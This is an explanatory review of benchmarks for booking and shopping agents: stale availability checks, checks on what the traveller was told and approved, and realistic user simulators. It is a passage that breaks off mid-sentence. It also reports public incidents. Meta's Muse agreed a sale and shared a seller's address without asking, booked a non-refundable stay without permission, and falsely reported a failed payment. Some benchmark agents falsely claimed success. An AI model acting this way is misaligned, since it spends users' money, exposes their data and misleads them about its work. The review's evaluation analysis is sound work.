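Few researchers have studied stale checks in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, lists only two papers in this category, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents*. For the second, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change between the agent's plan and its click. They found the problem to be widespread. Their remedy is to inspect the page again immediately before acting, much like repeating a search after the customer says yes.

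Gaia2 measures how well agents handle changes. Its clock keeps running and events keep arriving while the model generates a response. In one task, the agent has arranged for the user to view a property with a friend, and must update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The table gives the share of tasks each model passed. All the models date from 2025.

| Model | Carrying out a series of changes | Adapting to new events | Acting on time |
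|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 62.1% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 17.5% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 scored zero on the timed tasks mostly because it was slow. It passed 34.4% of them when Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while it generated its answers. An agent that reasons for a long time between searching and booking therefore acts on older availability information. But Gaia2 notifies the agent of important events, whereas a real booking site seldom announces that someone else has taken the room. Gaia2's scores therefore show how agents react to notifications, not whether they recheck availability unprompted.

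*EnvOS* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It changes the data behind the apps during a task, in some runs without notifying the agent, and reports that some agents confidently claimed success on tasks they had failed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) also changes information after the agent has read it, but its 40 tasks are questions about texts.

Looking things up more often isn't enough by itself. In *StoreBench* (2026), an agent runs an online shop whose market keeps changing while it works, and its final score was about the same across a tenfold range in the amount of reading. In Gaia2, models that made more calls tended to score higher, but that may be because better models explore more. For a booking, one search just before the purchase is more useful than ten at the start of the conversation.

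None of these tests measures how often agents book something that has sold out since they checked. TOCTOU-Bench includes travel tasks but only labels where a stale check could occur, and *EnvOS* makes silent changes but isn't about bookings. An evaluator could combine the two by selling the last room after the agent searches but before the customer confirms, without telling the agent. Running this once with a tool that refuses the booking and once with a tool that accepts it would show whether the agent checks again and whether rechecking affects the outcome.

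## CRAB-Bench: checking what the traveller was told before the booking

A flight, a hotel room and a museum ticket can all be available but not work together as a trip, for example if the room is free only from the day after the flight lands. *CRAB-Bench*, published in June by Carnegie Mellon University researchers Wang, Sivaraman and Li (2026), tested agents on 200 trips that each need an outbound flight, a return flight, a hotel and an attraction. It also compared what the agent told the traveller with what the agent then booked.

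### Many right answers among thousands of near misses

In one example, a traveller wants to fly from Chicago to Pittsburgh on any day between 20 and 25 June and stay three nights. The flights must leave in the morning, the hotel must have at least three stars, and everything together must cost at most $1,200. The star rating concerns only the hotel. The budget links all the parts of the trip, and another link is that the hotel stay can't begin before the flight arrives. If $C$ is the set of all these constraints, and $c(x)$ is 1 when trip $x$ meets constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise, the trip is valid if

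$$\prod_{c \in C} c(x) = 1$$

To build a task, a program generates one to four valid trips, then fills the booking database with near misses. Some break a single requirement, such as a flight that leaves at midday. Others seem to fit on their own but can't be combined into a valid trip. For example, a $400 hotel fits a $700 budget, but not if every suitable flight costs $350.

The 50 hardest tasks have exactly one valid trip and about 2,030 near misses each. Tasks that start from four valid trips end up with 53 on average, because parts of different trips can often be recombined. Two trips that differ in all four parts can give up to $2^4 = 16$ valid trips.

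τ-bench's comparison with a single correct database would fail 52 of those 53 trips. Wang and colleagues instead test each requirement on whatever the agent booked, so every valid trip passes. Like AppWorld's tests, though, this method can miss a duplicate booking or payment unless one of the requirements rules it out.

The links between parts made the tasks much harder. The four agents passed between 27% and 62% of tasks when the traveller had to leave on a fixed day, but only 8% to 33% when any of five days would do. Tasks with a flexible date had an average of 5.5 active links, compared with 2.5 for those with a fixed date. The pass rates are rough because they seem to come from only the hardest 50 tasks, since they fit groups of 26 and 24.

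### Six checks on what the agent said

A trip that meets every requirement still fails if the agent's messages don't match it. Code runs six checks:

- Name: the agent must have told the traveller the name of the hotel or attraction before booking it.
- Identifier: the flight, hotel or attraction code that the agent enters in the booking tool must appear in an earlier message to the traveller.
- Item price: a price that the agent quotes for an item must match the charge.
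- Total: an amount that the agent states before charging the card must match the charge.
- Summary: the total in the agent's closing summary must match the confirmed bookings in the database.
- Approved plan: the agent must book the items whose codes the traveller explicitly approved.

These checks compare names, codes and amounts, so they don't need an LLM judge. The airline agent that quoted Omar Rossi a $69 difference and then charged him $209 would fail the check on totals.

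Other rules cover how the conversation ends. If the agent has booked only part of the trip, such as two flights to Pittsburgh without accommodation, it must offer to transfer the traveller to a human, though it doesn't have to say what is missing. If it has booked nothing, for instance because the traveller gave up, the conversation can end without that offer. The agent may never declare a request out of scope, because every task has a solution.

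### Naming a hotel is not getting a yes

Wang and colleagues run a check only when the conversation mentions the thing it concerns. An agent that never states a total therefore can't fail the check on totals. (Names must be an exception, since leaving them out was the most common failure.) In this invented example, an agent books three nights at a hotel called the Marlow, code H214, for $330:

| Before the booking | Name and identifier | Total | Approved plan |
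|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions the Marlow and its code, and books before the traveller replies. | Pass | Not run | Not run |
| The agent also states the total and asks for approval. The traveller asks about breakfast, and the agent books. | Pass | Pass | Not run |
| The agent makes the same offer, and the traveller approves H214. | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the published description of the checks is complete, all three bookings pass, even though the traveller agreed only to the last one. The checks establish that the agent named what it was going to buy and gave no false price, but not that the traveller approved. Omar Rossi did say yes, but to a price that was wrong. An evaluator needs to check both that the user was correctly informed and that they agreed.

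CRAB-Bench already has a tool that lets the simulated traveller record approval of a payment in a database, so code could require that record before the charge. None of the published conversation checks requires this record.

Other tests make the approval easier to find. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), the agent must label each question it asks the user as a question about a preference, consent to share data, approval or something else. Booking creates an order for review, and only a separate confirming action makes it binding, so a script can check whether an approval question came before the binding step. *Concordat* (2026) enforces this sequence by giving the agent its booking and payment tools only right after the customer approves the exact action.

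*Concordat* also includes a simulated customer who is in a hurry and first answers a request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking." Under its instructions, the agent can't treat this as approval, so it has to restate the change and ask for a clear yes. A customer who says "just do it" after reading an offer has usually agreed to it, but this one also complains of having already said what they want, which could refer to the original request rather than the price the agent has just quoted.

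### What four agents booked and said

Wang and colleagues ran each agent with two kinds of simulated traveller. One was an ordinary, cooperative customer like those in τ²-bench, and the other came from RUSE, a simulator they built to behave more like a real person. The table gives the share of runs that passed the database checks, the conversation checks, and both.

| Agent | Ordinary: database | Ordinary: conversation | Ordinary: both | RUSE: database | RUSE: conversation | RUSE: both |
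|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 79% | 75% | 73% | 79% | 61% |
| GLM-5 | 76% | 70% | 64% | 56% | 65% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 62% | 52% | 62% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 47% | 63% | 45% | 28% | 63% | 20% |

With RUSE, Claude booked a valid trip more often than GLM-5 did but passed fewer runs overall. About 48% of Claude's valid trips failed a conversation check, compared with 29% for Qwen, 21% for GLM-5 and 16% for DeepSeek. An evaluator who checked only the database would have ranked Claude second instead of third.

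In 56% of the 280 failed checks on what agents said about their bookings, the agent hadn't named the hotel or attraction before booking it. Claude accounted for 84 of those cases. In 16%, the amount in a summary differed from the actual charge. In another 12%, or about 34 cases, the agent made the most serious error, booking something other than the plan the traveller had approved. Nearly all the failures at the end of conversations came from agents that left a trip half booked and didn't offer a transfer.

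Among valid trips, the share that failed a conversation check rose with RUSE for all four agents, from 4% to 29% for Qwen. The average conversation scores hardly changed between the two kinds of traveller, and Wang and colleagues conclude that RUSE mainly makes it harder to find a valid trip. But the average can stay level while communication gets worse, because agents that complete fewer trips have fewer chances to fail. For example, an agent that books no hotel can't fail for leaving out the hotel's name. With RUSE, Claude passed the conversation checks in about 74% of the runs where the trip was wrong or incomplete, but in only 52% of those where it was valid.

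### Travellers who reveal less

RUSE gives the simulated traveller a terse, neutral or impatient personality. The traveller writes short replies, gives only basic details at first, states preferences with little hedging, and corrects mistakes curtly. The traveller may mention the travel dates at once but withholds birth dates and seat preferences until the agent asks. Pass rates were 14 to 25 percentage points lower than with the ordinary traveller, a relative drop of 19% to 57%.

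Wang and colleagues call gradual disclosure the most damaging habit. This is plausible, but the published breakdown covers only Claude on the 50 hardest tasks, and the largest effect reported in the text is for short replies, which cut the pass rate from 48% to 20%.

Agents also cancelled bookings about twice as often or more with RUSE. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents booked on incomplete information instead of asking, but the evidence is weak because the cancellation rates were 2.1% at most. Surprisingly, impatient travellers didn't lower the success rate, perhaps because they said clearly when something was wrong.

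The traveller gave up early in a quarter of the 356 runs that failed the database checks, or about 89 runs. Switching to RUSE added roughly 136 database failures, so early quitting could explain up to two thirds of the increase if the ordinary traveller never gave up. An agent is partly to blame when it exhausts the traveller's patience, but not when the simulated traveller leaves too soon.

### UserBench and hidden preferences

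Gradual disclosure was also the central idea of an earlier travel test, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its simulated travellers have preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, but their opening message contains only basic facts about the trip. When the agent asks about a relevant topic, the traveller reveals a preference indirectly. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a packed schedule and like to minimize transit time.

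If the agent makes no progress for several turns, the traveller volunteers a preference. Qian and colleagues therefore separately report the share of preferences the agent obtained by asking. When agents could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, Claude 4 Sonnet obtained the most by asking (26% of all preferences), and the traveller volunteered another 8%. Qwen3-8B got more preferences by waiting (18%) than by asking (11%).

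In a second setting, agents could recommend several options and the score counted only the best. GPT-4o included a suitable option for 73% of the parts, compared with 36% when it could give only one, although it had learned just 15% of the preferences. Listing several options let it cover the possibilities without asking, but a booking agent can't do this because it has to choose one option to book.

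UserBench's agents only recommend options, so they never need approval, and the models in it are now old. Later tests have extended its method:

- *UserRL* (2025) turned it into a training environment that rewards questions about preferences but gives nothing for ones that are too vague.
- *AcCoRD* (2026) adds new ways for preferences to behave, including softer ones, and asks the agent to make between two and four bookings, each with exactly one option that satisfies everything.
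- *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has several travellers with conflicting wishes. It compares a table of what the agent believes each person wants with a hidden table of what they do want, so it measures what the agent understood and not just what it asked.

### How simulated customers differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with the 31 simulated customers they tried. Three words or fewer made up the whole message in 29% of people's messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as a simulated customer. One person, asked for a name and ZIP code, replied "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and needed three.

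People also judged a third of the runs with full reward on τ-bench to be failures or only partial successes. When surveyed on whether the agent had asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, they gave almost the same answers for rewarded and unrewarded runs, so the reward is almost no guide to how customers felt about the questions.

RUSE takes its four habits from this study, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare RUSE with real travellers. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their own prompt to make the simulated customer more realistic, it became less polite and held back more information, as people do. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. RUSE's prompt limits hedging, so it may avoid that mistake. Still, GPT-5.2's success was 18% lower with real people than with the easiest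 simulated customer, which is slightly less than the smallest drop caused by RUSE. The tasks and agents were different, but real travellers may be easier to serve than RUSE.

However, simulated customers don't always make an agent look better than real ones do. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five. Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be chance, because an agent with a low but nonzero success rate on a task can easily fail it five times in a row. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop on the moderate tasks.

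The causes of failure differed too. In 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the customer alone for 62% and the agent alone for 24%. With simulated customers, the figures were 40% and 49%. But the participants were playing a role, and someone told to return a lamp can misread the instructions in a way that a customer with an unwanted lamp would not. The success rate was 11 points lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer would miss.

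For an evaluator who counts clarifying questions, the worst fault in a simulated customer is answering before the agent asks. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. This changed the average reward by 15.2 points. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the customer broke its instructions, most often by disclosing something too early. Early disclosure had little effect on the reward, so it would be missed by anyone looking only at the scores, but it means the agent no longer needs to ask for that information. AppWorld-UL reduces this problem by restricting the customer to answering questions.

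Comparisons between conditions may be more reliable than the scores themselves. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested the same agent with four different simulated users on 60 tasks, and human participation always helped, though by different amounts.

Evaluators also need a reliable way to judge the quality of a simulated user. In a separate study, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three existing sets of quality measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a dropped requirement. Each set detected only five or six of the faults, and the combined scores even favoured users instructed to approve broken work. In a booking test, such a user would accept any hotel at any price, so the agent's request for confirmation would not prevent a bad booking.

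### Customers who ask for something impossible

Real customers also make requests that no tool can fulfil. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult behaviour in bookings based on MultiWOZ and in τ-bench. One is asking for something impossible, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no option for seats. The other three are going off on tangents, losing their temper after delays, and sending fragments such as "Book train, 2". Agents should have declined the impossible requests and completed the rest of the task, but these requests lowered the success rate of all five agents.

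The simulator tracks which facts the customer has given and makes sure the agent eventually gets them all. It also stops the customer from ending the conversation while the agent is waiting for confirmation, which would have prevented GPT-5's phantom booking for Sophia Taylor. Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks that should have ended in a transfer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers far too readily. CRAB-Bench's rule about offering a transfer could reward the same habit if an agent gave up after booking one flight, but the agent would still fail the database check because the hotel was missing.

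A difficult customer can also make a task impossible, and a low score is then weak evidence about the agent. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, audited 872 conversations from an earlier test with varied customer personalities and found that the simulated customer had made a task-critical error in 28% of them. Their method repeatedly rewrites a customer's personality to make an agent fail more often, and discards versions that cause too many failures by breaking the task. In the final test, at most 2.5% of the failed runs they examined contained a task-critical customer error.

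With these customers, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 86.7% to 76.7% on airline tasks and from 78.4% to 71.6% on shopping tasks. Xie and colleagues chose the personalities for their difficulty, so the lower scores don't measure how the agent handles average customers.

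## Shopping agents in public use: tests and unapproved purchases

Customers now also let agents make real purchases with the customers' cards. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. Evidence from public use is much more limited than evidence from research benchmarks, and consists mainly of one large test by a card company and reports of individual mistakes, some of them second-hand.

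### Visa's test of 22 models

On 5 November, Visa (2026) published results for 22 models from 12 laboratories. Each model attempted 15 shopping tasks three times, for 990 runs in all. The products included televisions, laptops and personal-care appliances. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that the customer was also an AI agent, which volunteered only part of its list of needs.

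In one task, the customer wants a new television. They mention a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier, but the agent has to find out their budget and other requirements, such as support for gaming and for the video format of the family's recordings. A run passes only if the agent uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which is to buy nothing if no product fits. Visa added the first condition so that an agent can't pass with a lucky guess, so a run like trace B of the Lyon booking would fail.

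Visa calls this the first commerce benchmark to combine the two conditions. The method is less new than the claim suggests, because AppWorld-UL had already required agents to get the correct result and ask all the necessary questions in July, in tasks that included purchases from a simulated Amazon.

The models passed 57.2% of runs. The two best models each passed 37 of their 45 runs (82.2%), and the worst passed 13 (28.9%). Roberts reports that a Google Gemini model and a Meta model tied for first, a Claude model came third at 76%, and an OpenAI model came sixth at 64%. First and third place differ by only three runs, so another round of testing could easily change the order.

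Models passed all three attempts at a task in 34.2% of cases. If every run had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would be about 19%. Differences in model ability and task difficulty would produce such a gap. Even so, a customer whose agent succeeded once couldn't count on it to succeed again.

The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. A model has to uncover every requirement to pass, so the scoring partly creates this link, as it did in AppWorld-UL. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for the value of asking than it looks.

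### What the failed purchases were

Visa reports that 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. That is about 229 runs, or 23% of the total. Press summaries have simplified this figure. The Hungarian news site Infostart, for example, reports that in 54% of failures the models recommended buying a product that didn't meet the customer's needs. Visa's definition is wider. It includes runs in which the model bought without uncovering all the requirements, so some of the purchases may have been the right television by luck.

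Visa's announcement doesn't separate the two groups, though the difference would matter to a customer because only one group has to return the television.

A Taiwanese report of the same test, 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives a pass rate of 56.6%, with 53% of failures ending in a purchase. The two reports differ by about six runs in 990, too few to affect any conclusion.

The test clearly covers clarifying questions, but probably not availability checks. Visa's announcement doesn't mention stock. An agent must decline to buy when nothing fits, but Visa describes this as a case where no item meets the customer's requirements, not one where the item is unavailable. The agent in trace D also booked nothing, but because the hotel was full. The test doesn't cover confirmation either. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later, so for now a "purchase" is the agent's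 decision to buy, and an agent that would charge the card without asking can still score 100%. The published figures also don't count unneeded questions, although Roberts writes that the agent had to obtain the missing information in a reasonable time.

Visa has a commercial interest in agent shopping because it earns money from payments through its network. It has signed up more than 100 partners to connect agents to its payment system, and names Amazon's "Buy for Me" and Meta's smart autofill among the products already in use. In announcing the test, Visa cited a survey in which only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them, then presented its own products for agent commerce as a response. The weaknesses it reports are in the models, and it hasn't yet tested the payment step, where it sells its services. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and outsiders can check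 some of Visa's work because it has published replays of the runs and a version of the test that anyone can try. It would still be better for someone without a stake in the market to repeat the test.

### Approval of a task and approval of a purchase

Shopping agents differ in when they ask for approval. According to Infostart, Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys a product automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set. Google's Universal Cart tracks prices and stock but doesn't buy automatically. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet buys with the customer's approval, and is so far open only to US subscribers of its Pro plan.

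A price trigger isn't necessarily careless. A customer who writes "buy this pair of shoes in size 42 if it drops to €90" has named the item and the price in advance, which comes close to approving a specific purchase. But the customer hasn't seen the delivery date, the returns policy or the seller, any of which could change before the price drops. An evaluator would have to decide which details the instruction fixed and require a new approval if any other detail mattered.

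Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that Meta's rule for Muse is to ask permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. A developer can measure how often an agent follows such a rule by running it on tasks that require approval and calculating its recall for confirmations, which is the share of write actions before which it stopped and asked.

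A high rate can still leave many unapproved purchases. If an agent asks before a share $r$ of purchases, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one unapproved purchase in $n$ is

$$P = 1 - r^n$$

The rates in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Share of purchases with a request for approval | At least one miss in 10 purchases | At least one miss in 50 purchases | Misses per million purchases |
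|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | 100,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 1,000 |

Not every missed approval does harm, because the customer would often have agreed. But misses probably aren't independent. If an agent tends to skip approval for a certain kind of purchase, a customer who makes that kind often will have a much worse experience than average. Developers should therefore report the miss rate separately for payments, cancellations and messages to other people.

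Showing that an agent rarely skips approval also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 independent purchases with no failures. If Visa had checked for approval in its 45 runs per model and found no failures, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 6%.

The count also depends on what the developer treats as a write action. Payment is an obvious one, but an agent can also commit its customer by sending an ordinary message.

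### The keyboard sale

In late September, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a keyboard. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse accepted a low offer for the keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and agreed to a pickup, all without asking him. The buyer drove 30 minutes to get there. Robb was out, but at 9:27 p.m. the buyer received an automatic reply that read "Yep I'm here!" Robb found out only after the buyer had left.

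EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) connects the mistake to a standing setting that let Muse handle Marketplace messages. Robb had expected another request for approval before anyone visited. Infostart reports Meta's response that he had authorized Muse to send messages on his behalf. Both accounts may be accurate, since Robb had approved sending messages in general but not the specific price, buyer or evening.

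Muse therefore skipped both a confirmation and something like an availability check, since a pickup needs the seller to be at home just as a hotel booking needs a free room. Muse told Robb afterwards that its replies should stop claiming he was home when it couldn't verify that. A single message to Robb ("€X, tonight between 8 and 10, at your address, all right?") would have covered both.

A test that graded only the result might miss the first fault. If the task was to sell the keyboard and the answer key contained a sale, Muse's agreement would look like progress. A rule about the order of events, like those in ToolSandbox, would catch the fault by requiring Robb's approval before the message that accepted the pickup. But a program that checked only for calls to a payment or booking tool would miss it, because Muse made the commitment in a message. An evaluator would have to examine what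 Muse promised in each message, probably with an LLM judge.

Mint points out that the screenshots come from Robb and don't show why Muse gave out the address. Someone would need Meta's logs to find the cause.

### The Airbnb stay

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse, many of them from a group where Meta employees report problems. In one case, according to an employee's own account, Muse "booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission" (Reuters, quoted in Waldvogel, 2026). Meta called the examples Reuters raised "isolated incidents".

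The missing behaviour is confirmation, and the non-refundable rate made it especially important. Which test would have caught the mistake depends on what the employee had asked Muse to do. There are at least three possibilities:

- The employee had asked for something unrelated. The correct final state then contains no booking, and τ-bench's comparison of databases would fail the run.
- The employee had asked Muse to find places to stay. The correct final state again contains no booking, so the same comparison would work.
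- The employee had asked Muse to book a place, and it chose one without presenting it first. If the stay met every requirement, the database could match the answer key, and only a check for approval before the booking would catch the fault.

The first possibility, that an agent makes a booking nobody asked for, is the hardest to test. Booking benchmarks start with a customer's request, so they seldom give the agent a chance to do this. An evaluator could leave the booking tool available during tasks about the weather or the customer's calendar and check that the agent never uses it.

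An evaluator would also have to check whether a booking exists. Other employees reported that Muse had messaged them about product orders they hadn't placed. Meta said the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of the messages that employees had flagged as possible mix-ups between accounts. A false report of a purchase is a different fault from an unapproved purchase, and Airbnb's list of reservations would show which one occurred.

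### Two rooms for one stay

In a third Muse incident, an approved booking later went wrong. The Information first reported it in *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The details below come from a summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). AI agents wrote the summary and no person read it before publication, so these details are less certain than those of the keyboard sale.

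A journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had made two reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one so the journalist would not pay another $408 plus taxes and fees.

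The journalist had asked for this booking, so the agent's mistake was failing to check the result. It should have looked at the list of reservations first, as should the agent in the SkyTour run, which reported a booking that had apparently failed. The summary doesn't include a reason for the second reservation, but the most likely one is that the agent tried again after the first attempt appeared to fail.

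A comparison of the whole final database would catch the extra room, but separate checks might miss it, as AppWorld's tests missed Abrich's duplicate payment request. To provoke the mistake, an evaluator could have the payment tool accept the charge but return an error message. A careful agent would look up the reservation, find it and stop. The test should include some runs where the payment really fails, because an agent that never retries after an error would otherwise look just as careful.

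### The $30,000 speaking slot

The most expensive of these cases involved an agent from the company Tasklet, not Muse. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up. He told the agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

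Heyneman's goal was clear, and the agent achieved it, but it had neither a price limit nor a reason to ask about one. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. If that happened here, the agent had a reason to ask which instruction took priority.

Either a clarifying question or a confirmation would have prevented the mistake. At the start, the agent could have asked how much Heyneman was willing to pay, but only if it realized that speakers sometimes pay. Once it had an offer, it could have stated the fee and waited for an answer, without having to anticipate anything. Confirmation is therefore the more dependable protection against costs that neither the customer nor the agent expected.

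AM-Bench's tasks with a missing constraint resemble this situation, and agents seldom asked a question in those tasks. Heyneman's agent would have received full marks on a test that only checked for a speaking slot. An evaluator could build a better test by giving the simulated customer a budget that the opening message leaves out, then offering a slot that costs far more than that budget. The agent would fail if it accepted the fee before the customer approved it.

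Lee, whose company sells such agents, advises against using them for shopping for now, although he thinks they are capable of it.

All four cases became public because something went wrong and somebody complained. They show that these mistakes happen outside the laboratory, but not how often. The number of successful purchases is unknown, and so is the number of unapproved ones that customers never noticed or didn't mind.

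### Who pays for an unapproved purchase

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer may have to pay for it. The US retailer Target updated its terms on 22 March to cover purchases by an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that once a customer authorizes the agent, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you." The terms also make the customer responsible for reviewing what the agent does, and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends. Target's normal returns policy still applies.

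That policy limits the damage from an unwanted television, but it wouldn't help with a non-refundable stay or a speaking slot, which the buyer can't return. Reviewing the agent's activity after the purchase would also come too late in those cases.

Banks reason similarly. US rules let cardholders dispute charges they didn't authorize, but the broadcaster KSL reports that several banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, warn that this may not cover a customer who authorized an agent that then misunderstood. Kiplinger, a personal-finance publication, compares the agent to a person who has been lent a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorized. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by agents. CBS News adds that the cover applies to eligible customers who use specified agents.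 Roberts says the general question of who is liable is unresolved.

These rules rest on the broad permission that a customer gives when setting up the agent. A record of approval for each purchase would provide more precise evidence, because it could distinguish three situations that look the same on a card statement:

1. The customer approved the purchase and later regretted it.
2. The customer approved one offer, and the agent bought another or paid a different price.
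3. The agent bought something without asking.

According to Thubron, Target's terms treat all three as authorized, so a record wouldn't automatically get the customer's money back. A record would matter more where a card company covers agents' errors, because someone then has to decide whether the agent made one. The agent's developer could also use it to show that the agent had done its job in the first situation.

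To be useful in a dispute, the record should show the offer exactly as the customer saw it, including the item, dates, total price and cancellation terms, along with the customer's answer and the time of both. The agent shouldn't write this record, since Muse reportedly gave a false account of a payment. Ordinary software can display the offer and store the customer's click. An evaluator could use the same record, which is much like the one CRAB-Bench's approval tool creates, to test for approval.

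## One hotel booking scored by each method

Scoring traces A to E of the Lyon booking requires some assumptions. The agent's written policy resembles τ-bench's, so it requires an explicit yes before a booking but doesn't mention availability. The customer knows two facts the agent needs, the nights and the price limit. In trace D, where the Tilleul is full, the customer also has a fallback, which the agent learns by reporting the problem. Every offer includes the hotel's name and code, and the customer answers it within a few minutes. Question precision counts the details the agent asked for, but not requests for approval.

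| Trace | Final state | Gated procedure score | Required questions asked | Question precision | Choice | Availability check | Statements before booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, checks, gets a yes | Pass | 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | Informed | Valid | Pass |
| B: guesses and books | Pass | 0 | 0 of 2 | Undefined | Lucky | Valid | Fail |
| C: never checks for a free room | Pass | 1 | 2 of 2 | 100% | Informed | None | Pass |
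| D: hotel full, books nothing | Pass | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | – | – | – |
| E: asks six questions | Pass | 1 | 2 of 2 | 33% | Informed | Valid | Pass |

Three columns don't apply to trace D because the agent booked nothing. The faults in C and E each appear in only one column, so an evaluator who left out that column would miss the fault.

### Where the columns disagree

The agent in trace B made a valid availability check. It searched for the nights it then booked, and the room was free. But its choice of nights was lucky, because it couldn't learn from the search whether the customer wanted them.

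B fails the gate because nobody approved the booking, not because the agent guessed. Cao and colleagues note that two of their six judgements no longer apply when there is no written policy or equivalent instructions. Without those two, B would score 1, because the agent said nothing false and did nothing that contradicted what the customer said.

A small change to B makes the columns disagree in another way. Suppose the agent guesses the nights but then writes, "Hotel Tilleul, Monday to Thursday, €354 in all, shall I book?" and the customer says yes. The run then passes the gate and the checks on statements. Its score for required questions depends on whether the simulated customer matches this offer to the stored question "Which nights?". If it doesn't match them, the run fails even though the customer approved the right stay.

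The label for the choice also depends on where the reviewer stops reading. The EgoUseBench reviewers read up to the step where the agent selected the item it kept, and at that point the agent was still guessing the nights. For a booking, it makes more sense to read up to the booking call, because the agent can still drop a selected room at no cost. By then the customer has confirmed the nights, so the choice is informed.

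In trace C, the choice counts as informed because the "informed" label concerns what the customer wanted, and the agent had asked the customer about that. The agent hadn't checked availability, so it was lucky that the hotel had a room. Trace C passes the gate only if the agent never claimed to have found an available room.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business systems, could catch C because it requires a travel run to pass every check that its task declares. These checks can cover actions, arguments, order, responses, the final state and forbidden actions. C would fail on order if the Lyon task declared that a room search must come before the booking, but would pass if the task writer forgot to declare it. In the benchmark's sample trip from New York to San Francisco, the agent searches for flights, books one, then searches for hotels and reserves one. An order check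 based on that sequence wouldn't catch an agent that books a non-refundable flight to a city with no free rooms.

Counting the required questions distinguishes the careful agent in trace D, which scores 3 of 3, from an agent that crashed on its first step, which scores 0 of 3. Checking the final state can't distinguish them.

Trace E has perfect recall and a precision of 2/6, so its Ask-F1, the combined score in HiL-Bench, is 50%. Chen and colleagues also report in AppWorld-UL how many more questions agents asked than the task required. The median on successful tasks was between 0 and 3 for each agent, so E's surplus of four would be high even among current agents. E would score 0 in CAR-bench, where one unneeded question fails the run. Cao and colleagues have a judge rate each agent's efficiency, but that rating covers redundant tool calls and is not part of the gate.

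### What the methods share and where they differ

All seven methods start from something that the agent doesn't know at the beginning, such as the nights or whether a room is free. All of them also need a record of the run and a rule for what counts as correct, although final-state grading uses very little of the record. They differ in four main respects:

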